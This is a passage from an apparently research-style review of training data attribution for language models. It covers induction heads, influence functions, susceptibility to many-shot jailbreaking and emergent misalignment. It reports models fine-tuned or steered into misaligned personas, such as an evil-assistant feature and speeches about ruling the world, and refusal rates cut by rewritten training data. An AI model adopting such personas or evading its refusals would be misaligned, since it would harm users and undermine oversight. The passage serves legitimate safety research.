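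The top samples were very repetitive. One was a settings file in XML, a format that wraps data in labels, with almost identical blocks of encoded text for different screen colours. Others were program code, a mathematics question full of LaTeX (a typesetting language), rows from a database, and a page of the same few letters repeated. A developer might discard much of this text as junk.

To test whether these samples promoted induction heads, Chen, Luo and Pan retrained the models, either ignoring the top-scoring samples, which made up at most a tenth of the total, or training on them an extra time. In all four model sizes, ignoring the samples slowed the formation of induction heads and duplicating them sped it up. Ignoring or duplicating the same number of random samples made little difference.

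Repetition explains only part of the effect. As a control, the researchers duplicated other samples that matched the top-scoring ones in repeated token pairs and triplets, text diversity, and type of source. These samples had a weaker effect. A score based only on where the head attends, and not on what it copies, also found less effective samples. So the method detects something useful beyond repeated phrases, though it is not clear what.

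The samples that scored highly for one induction head also scored highly for others in the same model, while their scores for most of the remaining heads were roughly ten times lower. Ignoring or duplicating these samples during training also changed the other induction heads.

Next, Chen, Luo and Pan tested whether the form of the samples was enough without their content. They used a language model to describe the patterns in the 2,000 top-scoring samples from the smallest Pythia model and write programs that generated new text with the same patterns. Adding this artificial text raised the induction scores of all four models by about 10% to 16% at the end of the interval. In the 160-million-parameter model, the increase was 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for artificial text based on that model's own top samples. These results support the idea that structure produces copying whatever the subject.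 They also suggest that a developer could look for influential patterns in a small model before training a larger one.

### Why deleting the top documents is not enough

The top-scoring samples affected how quickly the induction heads formed but had little effect on how strong they eventually became. If a developer deleted the most influential tenth of the corpus to make the model copy less, the finished model would probably copy about as well as before.

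Induction heads developed even when Chen, Luo and Pan made training ignore a random 95% of the samples in the interval. The remaining 5% was ordinary text with its usual share of repetition, so the result shows that induction heads can develop from a small amount of text, but not that they can develop without repetition. Aoyama and colleagues found that the heads did not form when too few passages contained a repeated word pair.

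The influential samples were also spread evenly through the interval, although the heads appeared quite suddenly. Replacing the influential samples from one stretch of training with those from an earlier or later stretch worked about equally well. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the model steadily accumulates a signal from repetitive text until the head emerges, and that highly repetitive samples make it emerge sooner.

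They also report that in-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads, and take this as causal evidence that the heads support it. They measure in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the average loss on the first 50. If a model's loss is 4.0 near the start and 3.2 at the 500th token, the score is −0.8, which means the earlier text helped. However, Şahin and colleagues found with HAPAX that this kind of score mostly reflects copying. A model that reuses names and phrases from earlier in a passage will do well on it, whether or not it can work out a new task from examples. The experiment is therefore good evidence that repetitive documents promote copying, but much weaker evidence that they promote the abstractive learning that many-shot jailbreaking seems mainly to depend on.

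For larger models, Chen, Luo and Pan calculated scores but did no retraining. In OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the top samples contained looser repetition, such as tables with a figure for each month and lists of slightly different search phrases about shares in clothing companies. These look more like the parallel structures that matter for abstractive learning. Larger models may learn to copy partly from looser resemblances, but a handful of top samples can't establish that without retraining. Tracing the 7-billion-parameter model took 384 hours on an A100 chip, much less compute than pretraining it again would take.

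### A Bayesian alternative

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Researchers have used it to measure how part of a model responds when the training data shift slightly towards some kind of text. They call this response "susceptibility", a term from physics, where it can describe how a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field. This response is different from how easily a prompt steers a model, so the symbol χ is a less confusing name for it.

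Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, estimate χ without retraining. They start from a trained model and make many small random changes to the weights of one part, such as an attention head, favouring changes that keep the overall loss low. For each altered version they record φ, the rise in the model's average loss L, and ℓ, the loss on one particular token in its context. Then

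χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Suppose three altered versions of a head raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the loss on the second "ferry" in a passage exceeds the average by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The covariance is about 0.013, so χ is −0.013. Damage to the head hurts the prediction of "ferry" more than most, which suggests that the head normally helps with it. A positive χ suggests that the head works against the prediction.

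This formula is closely related to influence functions. If φ is the loss on a test example instead of the average loss, χ becomes a Bayesian version of an influence score. In the bakery example, both methods give −0.1, up to a constant factor, as long as the random changes to θ are small. Influence functions require inverting a matrix of curvatures (the Hessian), whereas χ is estimated by random sampling.

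Baker and colleagues calculated χ for each of the 16 attention heads in a 3-million-parameter model, using tokens from many kinds of text, and looked for the main patterns of variation in the resulting table. The largest pattern concerned word boundaries and accounted for over 95% of the variation. The second accounted for under 2%, but it separated the induction heads and the earlier heads that feed them from the rest of the model. This held in four models with different random seeds. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that this second pattern grew during training as the induction heads formed.

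The approach also works on somewhat larger models. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) sorted tokens by their χ values in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model and found 510 interpretable groups, including sentence openings, exponents in formulas and commas between email addresses. The groups remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. None of these studies changed the training data, so the groups are only candidates for corpus features that shape a model.

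### Reweighting the data to order

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use χ to decide how to change the data. For small changes, they write

change in the model = χ × change in the data

where χ is now the whole table of responses, with a row for each part of the model and a column for each token in its context. Someone who wants a certain change in the model can solve this equation for the change in the data that should produce it.

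Wang and Murfet tried this on the induction heads of the 3-million-parameter model. The relevant tokens were mostly repeats of unusual word sequences. In a biology abstract, for example, the long name of an enzyme stood out from its second appearance onwards. They retrained the model with the loss on such tokens multiplied by zero, one, two or four, using four random seeds for each setting.

Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with a weight of zero. They formed earlier and ended up stronger with weights of two and four. Models with ordinary weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of four often had three. As a side effect, the zero weighting changed how the model responded to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets.

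This result is stronger than the delay Chen, Luo and Pan produced by ignoring samples. The likely reason is that they removed at most a tenth of the samples, and only for part of training, so the model still gained from copying repeated phrases in the rest. Wang and Murfet removed most of that gain throughout the text and from the start of training, much as HAPAX does. Together, the experiments suggest that induction heads have an identifiable source in the corpus, but that it is spread through nearly all of the text, so a developer could not remove it by deleting a particular set of documents.

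Wang and Murfet's other experiment is closer to the problem of steering, because it concerns behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small models to recognise correctly nested brackets, but a model could fit the training data equally well by checking the nesting or by counting whether there were as many opening as closing brackets. For testing, they kept strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers in the wrong order and so distinguish the two rules. Across 100 models trained on the original data, average accuracy on these strings was 31%, and most models had learned to count.

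Using χ, Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would favour one rule over the other. When they added strings properly nested except for extra closing brackets at the end, all 100 new models learned to count, and accuracy fell to 0.4%. Adding strings with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets raised it to 49.7%. Both rules give the same answer on all the added strings, so the data changed how the models generalised without directly training them on the answer to the test.

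The increase to 49.7% happened in an unexpected way. According to the theory, training should favour whichever rule needs less precisely set weights. The added strings were meant to increase the precision needed for counting, but they reduced it for both rules, and more so for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes may have been too large for a formula that assumes small ones. That would also be a problem for anyone trying to calculate what to change in a full pretraining corpus.

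Another weakness is that estimates of χ depend on sampling random changes that are supposed to stay close to the trained model. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that the standard sampler for this kind of sampling moves each weight of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model by several times the weight's own size, enough to change the model's predictions.

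### What it would take to attribute a many-shot curve

To trace susceptibility itself, researchers would have to apply these methods to a model's behaviour as the number of shots grows. Influence functions are suitable in principle because f can be any smooth quantity, such as the log odds of an insulting reply after 64 insulting examples. But a score for that quantity alone would mix the model's prior tendency to insult people with its response to the examples. Bigelow and colleagues model the log odds without activation steering as b + γN^(1−α), so a useful attribution has to separate b from γ.

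Influence scores can be added and subtracted. A document's influence on b is its influence on the log odds with no shots. Subtracting this from its influence on the log odds at 64 shots leaves its influence on the evidence term. If α stays fixed at 0.5, the evidence term at 64 shots is 8γ, so dividing by eight gives the influence on γ. The table shows this calculation for three invented documents.

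| Document | Influence at 0 shots | Influence at 64 shots | Influence on b | Influence on γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story about a rude robot | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Phrase book in two columns | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Transcript of a long exchange of insults | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

A ranking by influence at 64 shots alone would put the phrase book above the robot story without showing that they work in different ways. Separate rankings for b and γ would test the hypothesis that content sets the prior odds and structure sets the strength of the evidence. If the hypothesis is right, the documents that most influence b should be about rudeness, assistants or both, and those that most influence γ should have repetitive or parallel forms on any subject. Researchers would need to measure influence at several shot counts, since a document might also affect α.

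Averaging the prompts' gradients before searching the corpus would reduce the compute needed. Even with 200 different requests at each number of shots, the search would need only one combined gradient for b and another for γ. It would still require a gradient for every document, which would take roughly as much compute as pretraining. Searching a sample of the corpus would take less compute, but could miss rare documents with a large effect on b.

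Three problems are harder than the amount of compute required. First, the calculation has to include the attention weights, which Grosse and colleagues left out. Second, it has to cover the right part of training. Chen, Luo and Pan could concentrate on the short interval in which an induction head forms, but nobody has identified a similar interval for the many-shot curve, and there may not be one. Third, the curves that matter most come from post-trained models, but the documents to be traced are from pretraining. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends influence functions to models trained in several stages. Beginning with a base model would be simpler, since Arora and colleagues have already measured many-shot curves in one.

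Researchers would then have to check the scores by retraining, which takes a lot of compute. Chen, Luo and Pan used about 800 GPU-hours in total for their small Pythia models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traced how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its scores this way. A model has to be considerably larger before it has personas and refusals worth studying. At the scale of Tice and colleagues' models, comparing the effect of removing the documents with the most influence on γ with that of removing random ones would take many times more GPU-hours, even with only a few seeds.

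Such an experiment might well work better for b than for γ. Tice and colleagues changed the prior odds with a fairly small set of synthetic documents. If γ depends on parallel phrasing, its sources are probably as widespread as those of induction heads, and removing the top-scoring documents might barely change the slope of the curve.

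## Whether attribution scores identify causes

Someone who reads the highest-scoring documents for a behaviour will usually notice a feature they share, but testing whether that feature caused the behaviour requires retraining the model. Reading the documents is enough to check whether they resemble the behaviour. Retraining without them tests whether the model would then behave differently, and retraining on versions with the shared feature altered tests whether that feature is what mattered.

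### When the wrong feature gets the credit

Suppose researchers want to know which documents make a model more likely to insult the user after 64 insulting examples, and a transcript of an online argument gets an attribution score of 0.10. The transcript is full of insults, but it also consists of two people taking turns in short lines of the same form, so the researchers can't conclude from the score alone that the insults are responsible.

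The researchers then score two altered copies of the transcript. The copy that replaces the insults with compliments still scores 0.09, while the copy that retells the insults as a continuous story scores 0.01. Almost all of the original score therefore came from the turn-taking that accompanied the insults rather than from the insults.

Deleting such transcripts and retraining would remove the turn-taking along with the insults, so the model might well become harder to steer, and the researchers would think they had been right about the insults. They would discover their mistake only if they removed the insults and kept the turn-taking.

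### Searching for text with a known property

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) tested whether influence functions pick out text that is known to matter. They trained GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that had a particular property. One property was the correct use of words like "anymore", which fits in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore". Removing these sentences reduced the largest model's accuracy at distinguishing such pairs from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model had evidently learned the rule from these sentences, so a good attribution method should rank them highly.

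For each test question, the researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property. The share reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but no more than 51% for words like "anymore" and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". A keyword search found the reflexives every time. Many of the high-scoring sentences that lacked the property were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to say "The boy hurt himself".

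The results for facts were worse. When the question was about two linked names, such as Paris and France, only 19% of the top ten sentences contained both names, and 66% contained just one. About 22% were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think the fragments ranked highly because their method adjusts for the size of each sentence's gradient, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. If so, length raised the fragments' scores much as turn-taking raised the invented transcript's.

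The scores were more informative about groups of sentences. On average, sentences with the property scored higher than the rest for most combinations of property, method and corpus size. Subtracting a sentence's influence on the wrong answer from its influence on the right one also helped, and was essential for reflexives and words like "anymore". The log odds of an insulting reply already contain a similar contrast, so they are a better target for attribution than the probability of one particular insult.

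All of these results come from small models with one random seed each. Sindlinger and colleagues also did not retrain without the high-scoring sentences that lacked the property, so their experiment cannot show whether those sentences were attribution errors or unexpected causes.

### Removing high-scoring text and retraining

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* reports a test of such unexpected causes. The researchers trained five 67-million-parameter models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and scored every sentence for its influence on 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they selected the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that did not show it directly, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the models without the selected sentences, and separately without random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

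Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for every phenomenon in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The damage was mostly limited to the phenomenon in question, where the median loss was 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points on the others. The researchers chose the sentences using one set of test questions and measured accuracy on another, so the effect was not limited to the questions used to choose them.

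Resemblance was a poor guide to these causes. Removing 60,000 sentences that shared vocabulary with the test questions did less damage, and so did removing 60,000 direct examples, for the five phenomena that had that many.

This is good evidence that influence scores can identify groups of documents that matter. It doesn't show that a document with twice the score has twice the effect. The largest losses generally came from phenomena the models had barely learned. The third claim also remains open. Shared structure is a plausible explanation, because for the 11 phenomena where the researchers could compare structure, high-scoring sentences met the relevant structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random ones. But nobody tested this by altering the structure and retraining.

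### When deletion does little

Fine-tuning experiments have been much less encouraging. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* scored fine-tuning examples for their influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. In four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, deleting the top-scoring 2.5% of examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in those examples while keeping the questions had a strong effect in the intended direction, larger than the effect of rewriting random examples.

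They repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model's refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the model's scores on HarmBench, which tests such refusals. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 0.841.

| Change to the examples | Examples predicted to promote refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Given double weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Answers rewritten to favour refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
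| Answers rewritten to oppose refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the training examples that influence scores flagged as causes of refusal reduced refusal less than deleting random examples did, and doubling the weight of the flagged examples also reduced it. Rewriting their answers to oppose refusal cut the refusal score in half. But rewriting adds new content, so this result is evidence that influence scores can find places where new content is especially effective, which is useful to a developer, and not that the original content caused refusal. Rewriting the answers to favour refusal also had a drawback, since the score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless requests, fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

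The grammar experiment and this one both removed about 2.5% of the data, so the amount doesn't explain why only one had a clear effect. One likely reason is that the grammar models had to learn everything from the corpus, while the fine-tuned models may have already learned much of their tendency to refuse in earlier training. Another is that when a model can learn the same thing from thousands of documents, it can still learn it from those that remain after some are removed.

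Both explanations would make it harder to trace susceptibility to steering. Redundancy would be the bigger problem because so much text teaches pattern-following. Researchers can score and remove larger groups of text, but removing a large enough group starts to resemble changing the whole corpus.

### Disagreement between methods

Influence functions are only one way to attribute behaviour to data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods fall into four families, which rely on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model (numerical summaries of a text's meaning), or shared words. Rankings from different families had little in common, and gradient-based rankings were almost uncorrelated with embedding-based ones. Agreement within a family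 was moderate at best.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families. Even high accuracy does not show that two methods agree, because the test fits a separate weight for each query and the weight can be negative. Two methods that ranked the documents in opposite orders would count as perfectly predictable from each other.

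Disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, and two methods that agreed could both be wrong because they share a flaw. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could try several methods and report the one that supports their preferred explanation.

Defenders of influence functions can reply that some methods approximate the right quantity better than others, and Sindlinger and colleagues found some support for this. A version that ignored curvature was consistently the weakest of the three they compared, and K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, was the best on all four grammatical phenomena. But a method with a cruder estimate of curvature was slightly better on facts, and the extra correction in EK-FAC brought no clear improvement. Better curvature estimates seem to help, but they leave much of the problem unsolved.

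### Influence at different stages of training

The same document can help a model at one stage of training and hinder it at another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a small network that learned facts about plants and animals. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, an example about a dog improved its predictions about a sparrow. Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, the same example made those predictions worse.

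They then tested the effect of timing in a language model with 3 million parameters. For one period of 500 steps, they gave four times the usual weight to tokens that completed a repeated word pair. Without this change, induction heads formed after about 7,000 steps. Extra weight after step 4,000 or step 5,000 made them form sooner. The same extra weight during the first 500 steps, or soon after step 1,000, delayed them or kept stable ones from forming. All the models had the same starting weights and data order, which isolates the effect of timing, but other seeds might not have the same sensitive period.

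Some methods add up a document's effects over the whole of training instead of relying on the finished model, but effects in opposite directions can then cancel out. A document with an influence of 0.05 early on and −0.04 later would have a total of 0.01. That total may be a fair estimate of the effect of deleting the document, but it doesn't show that the document mattered at both stages. Moving such a document to a different point in training might have more effect than deleting it.

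### Randomness in training

Scores also change with the order of the training data, so *f-INE* defines influence by how easily one could tell models trained with a set of documents from models trained without it. If the results for both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, its measure μ is the difference between their means, in standard deviations.

Suppose the log odds of an insulting reply after 64 examples average 1.0 in models trained with certain documents and 0.5 in models trained without them. If the standard deviation between training runs is 0.25, the size of μ is 2, and comparing one model from each group will get the sign of the effect wrong about 8% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1, the size of μ is 0.5 and the comparison will get the sign wrong about 36% of the time, even though the documents' average effect is the same.

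Measuring μ directly could take hundreds of training runs, so f-INE estimates it from gradients collected during a single run. One test added 50 examples with a negative slant on Joe Biden to the fine-tuning data of Llama 3.1 8B. The top fifth of the f-INE ranking contained over 60% of these examples, compared with 44% for an older gradient method and an expected 20% for a random ranking. Across the whole dataset, the f-INE scores also varied 64% less between runs. A method can repeat the same mistake in every run, so stability alone would not make the scores right, but the planted examples show that they were also somewhat more accurate.

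Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that data can change the spread of results across training runs without changing the average. In a simple prediction task, removing one data point hardly moved the average prediction but made predictions much less consistent across runs. If removing some documents affected steering similarly, the average flip point might stay the same while a few runs produced models that were very easy to steer. A developer who trains only one large model would want to know about that risk.

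The standard derivation of influence functions assumes that training ends at a unique minimum of the loss, which is not true of large neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove, under different assumptions, that influence functions approximate the result of tracing the effect of an example's weight through every step of a long training run. On this account, a score estimates how the distribution of possible models would shift, so a mismatch with a single retrained model doesn't refute it. The proof does not establish how good the approximation is for a particular language model.

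### Attribution in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which developers use in post-training, also complicates attribution. The model generates responses, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that changing the weight of one item can change all the data that come after it, because a slightly different model will generate different responses. Deleting a response from the finished record and training on the rest therefore doesn't show what would have happened without it.

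In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) built a test called BehaviorTrace around a behaviour with a known cause. Early in training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model received a bonus for some responses that contained the nonsense word "QZXBT", which it had begun to associate with another nonsense word in the prompt. In an earlier, very similar setup, removing the responses that earned the bonus made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common across three seeds, while removing random responses made no difference.

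The attribution methods found the responsible responses at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but they did so by identifying the period in which the model was learning. Within that period, they were no better than chance. Ranking training steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour, worked slightly better than the best attribution method on two of the three seeds. The bonus had made rewards more varied, which led to larger gradients.

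Nautiyal then scored individual responses newly generated by the partly trained models. By this stage the models nearly always produced the planted word, so responses containing it were also the most probable. A ranking by probability alone did at least as well as the gradient methods. After a correction for probability, the main method scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 on the three seeds, where 0.5 is chance. Generating new responses from the second model lowered the method's score from 0.624 to 0.526, so the method could seem to succeed or fail without any change to the model.

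This experiment used a single small model with an artificial behaviour, so attribution may work better elsewhere. More promisingly, the gradient of the planted word, taken where it appeared in real responses, pointed in a consistent direction on all three seeds. Scoring short stretches of text might therefore work better than scoring whole responses, in which a few important words contribute little to the total. But the important words may be harder to locate for a behaviour such as insulting the user.

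### A standard for steering

To show that a group of documents makes a model easier to steer, researchers should choose the group using one set of prompts and test its effect on another set. They should retrain the model without the group and compare the result with a model retrained without random documents that match the group in length, source and amount of repetition. They should also compare it with a model retrained without documents chosen by keyword search. They should train on each version of the corpus with several seeds and use the same post-training throughout. They should also check that the attribution scores do not simply rank documents by gradient size.

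Researchers would then have to measure behaviour at several shot counts, including zero, to separate an effect on the prior odds (b) from an effect on how much the model learns from each example (γ). They should also test a harmless task. If its curve flattens as much as the harmful task's, the documents taught in-context learning in general.

All this would establish the second claim, that removing the documents changes the behaviour. To establish the third, the researchers would have to change only the suspected feature. For the online argument, they could build one corpus that keeps the turn-taking but replaces the insults with compliments, and another that keeps the insults but retells them as stories. A developer who only wants a less steerable model could skip this step, but it matters to anyone who wants to apply the finding to a different corpus, because the documents there will be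 different.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* comes close to meeting this standard for the second claim, but it studies grammar rather than steering, and it required training 270 small models. With five seeds, the test for steering would need 20 models for the original corpus and the three removals, and another ten for the two altered corpora. If each run took 20,000 H100-hours, as in Tice and colleagues' experiment, all 30 would take 600,000 H100-hours. Continuing to train an existing model on each corpus would take much less compute, but it would show only whether the documents can change a susceptibility the model already has.

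## Villains, role-play and writing about AI as the source of personas

Fan pages about villains, role-play threads, and decades of fiction and commentary about dangerous AI are an obvious place for a model to have learned to write as a cynical schemer or a machine that wants to rule the world. Repetition and parallel phrasing may explain why a model continues a pattern, but not where it learned these personas. If models learn them from text that contains such characters, the second premise of the argument for traceability holds for the content of a corpus as well as its structure. Researchers have looked for the connection by searching for text that activates a finished model's misaligned personas, or by pretraining new models on altered text.

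### Persona features in four models

A model's activations are long lists of numbers in which many meanings overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries are called features, and many of them respond to something recognisable, such as sarcasm.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for personas in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and another copy on good advice about the same subject. Each copy then answered eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and a language model judged the answers. The copies trained on harmful advice gave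 misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, while those trained on good advice almost never did.

Next, they compared each feature's average activity in the two copies over 44 prompts. Both copies had been trained on the same subject, so a feature for medical vocabulary, for example, should be about equally active in both. Most of the features that differed were unrelated to alignment. Among the rest, harmful training had strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. It had weakened features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant.

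A feature can become more active without affecting behaviour. To test for an effect, Vetter and colleagues chose 126 promising features by reading descriptions of what activates them, and used activation steering to turn each one up in a well-behaved copy. Twenty-five of them produced misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The strongest was a Gemma 3 feature that normally activates on requests for an uncensored or evil assistant. Turning it up made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with 35% at most after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Features picked at random from those that had changed most almost never had such an effect. Turning features down in the misaligned copies reduced misalignment, and one Gemma 2 feature brought the rate close to 1%.

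The features produced more than one kind of villain. In Gemma 2, one led to speeches about ruling the world, another to lectures on the proper roles of men and women, and a third to calls for collective struggle. So a model seems to have several misaligned characters available.

Vetter and colleagues assume that the features come from pretraining, because they existed before the harmful fine-tuning. But all four models had already been through their developers' post-training, which may have included jailbreak attempts for the model to refuse, and a feature that detects such attempts could have formed then. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) makes an origin in post-training less likely for personas in general, because it reports that directions for persona traits appear very early in pretraining and that post-training never erases them. It does not establish which parts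 of the pretraining data produce these directions.

### The web pages that activate the features

To find out what kind of text might be responsible, Vetter and colleagues took a million web pages from an open pretraining corpus, split equally among 24 topics. For each of 23 features, they ranked the pages by the feature's average activation over all the tokens on the page. A 500-token page with a steady activation of 0.2 would therefore rank above a page of the same length where one token reached 50 and the rest stayed at zero, because that page would average only 0.1.

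The highest-ranked pages were about dark fictional characters, domination and coercion, or ways around restrictions, or they mocked something. Many were blogs and opinion posts on political or moral subjects, or fan pages describing fictional characters. The Gemma 3 feature for an evil assistant had the clearest villain profile, which suggests that the persona behind many jailbreaks has much in common with ordinary fictional villains. Pages that activated the sarcasm features shared a tone rather than a subject. For some features, no topic made up more than 10% of the top 1,000 pages.

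These rankings show which pages activate a feature, which may not be the pages the model learned it from. A model that had learned about villains only from Shakespeare could still have a villain feature that activates strongly on a comic-book fan page. A high rank can also be misleading. Few pages of adult content activated the features at all, but some of those did so intensely because adult advertising uses the same urgent, commanding language. The developers of the four models have also not published their pretraining data, so the million pages are only a stand-in. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge both limits and describe their evidence as correlational.

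### Fine-tuning on the pages

They then fine-tuned models on the pages. If text about villains carries the signal that makes a model misaligned, training on more of it might make the model act like a villain. They first used each feature's top 1,000 pages, unchanged, as answers to a generic request. This made the feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but the models' answers often looked like web pages.

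For a fairer test, they had a language model write a question that each page answered, and kept the 1,000 best pairs for each of three features. One version of the data kept the human author's wording and removed only web clutter. For the other, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer, using the page only as a starting point. They also repeated the experiment with random pages. The table gives the results for Gemma 3, with 1,000 pairs and the same learning rate throughout.

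| Training text | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, top-ranked pages | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Human-written, random pages | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| Synthetic pairs from top-ranked pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Synthetic pairs from random pages | 4.0% | 8.8% |

The human-written pages did not produce coherent misalignment. Their highest misalignment rate across the three models tested was 4.6%, and nearly a third of the answers in that case were incoherent. The synthetic pairs did produce coherent misalignment, and those made from the Gemma 3 feature's pages also produced it in Gemma 2, at rates of up to 10.8%.

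Across both Gemma models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times higher with synthetic pairs from top-ranked pages than with synthetic pairs from random ones. This evidence is fairly thin, because each condition had one fine-tuned model answering the same eight questions, and only one of the four comparisons was significant on its own. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content of the pages contributed more than the synthetic format. That fits the Gemma 3 results, but in Gemma 2, at the learning rate used in the table, pairs from random pages produced 3.8% misaligned answers, compared with 6.3% for pairs from top-ranked pages, so the format accounts for more than half of the misaligned answers.

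The human-written pages may also be more harmful than they look. An incoherent answer cannot count as misaligned, so a model that is incoherent a third of the time gets a low score whatever its character. In Gemma 3, top-ranked pages in human wording produced 2.7 times as many misaligned answers as random pages, about the same ratio as for the synthetic pairs. But in Gemma 2 and Llama, random pages produced more misaligned answers than top-ranked ones, so the Gemma 3 result may be due to chance.

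Synthetic pairs may work better because they have the form of an assistant's answer, or because of how language models phrase things. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant role instead of teaching a new one. A villainous answer to a user's question is much stronger evidence about how the assistant speaks than a blog post in a villain's voice. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern within the prompt, where harmful text had far more effect as examples of how to respond than as documents to consult.

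If this explanation is right, fine-tuning is a poor test of where a character came from. A page might have been essential to forming the villain during pretraining, yet fine-tuning the finished model on it might have no effect, because the model has already learned the villain and only needs something to elicit it. Testing whether such pages were essential would require adding or removing them before pretraining, which Vetter and colleagues did not have the budget to do.

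### Pretraining on more or less text about AI

Tice and colleagues did change the pretraining corpus, but only its text about AI. They pretrained one model on each of four corpora: the ordinary one, one with most of its text about AI removed, one with about 1% of added documents about well-behaved AI, and one with about 1% of added documents about misbehaving AI.

A keyword filter removed any page that named a fictional rogue computer, used a term such as "large language model", or mentioned a robot or similar entity alongside a word such as "dangerous". The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which was replaced with further samples from the remaining pages.

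The synthetic documents were based on 2,671 questions, each of which put an AI in a dilemma and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. For every question, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose the aligned action, and about 2,800 in which it chose the misaligned one. In each document, the AI explained why it had not chosen the other action. The documents were written as stories, film summaries, news articles, research papers or textbook chapters. Another 1,503 questions, based on textbooks about AI safety, had no matching documents and served as a held-out test. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The post-trained models were also prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

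| Pretraining text | Base model | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had the clearest effect, which carried over to held-out questions that had no matching documents. Documents about misaligned AI had a much smaller effect on the base model, and none on the held-out questions. They may have taught the model what an AI does in those particular dilemmas but little about AI in general.

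The benefit of removing text about AI is harder to interpret. The filter also removed a lot of technical writing about machine learning, so stories of rogue computers may not explain the whole difference between 45% and 31%. The model trained on ordinary text also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position. Tice and colleagues presented every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. Some of the ordinary model's 45% may therefore come from this position bias.

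It's also uncertain whether the documents about good AI created a consistent persona. Both sets of questions have the same two-option format and cover the same worries about AI, such as deception and power-seeking. On a personality questionnaire, the base models differed little in the five main personality traits. The documents lowered their scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of those differences. Tice and colleagues conclude that the documents may have a fairly narrow effect on personality.

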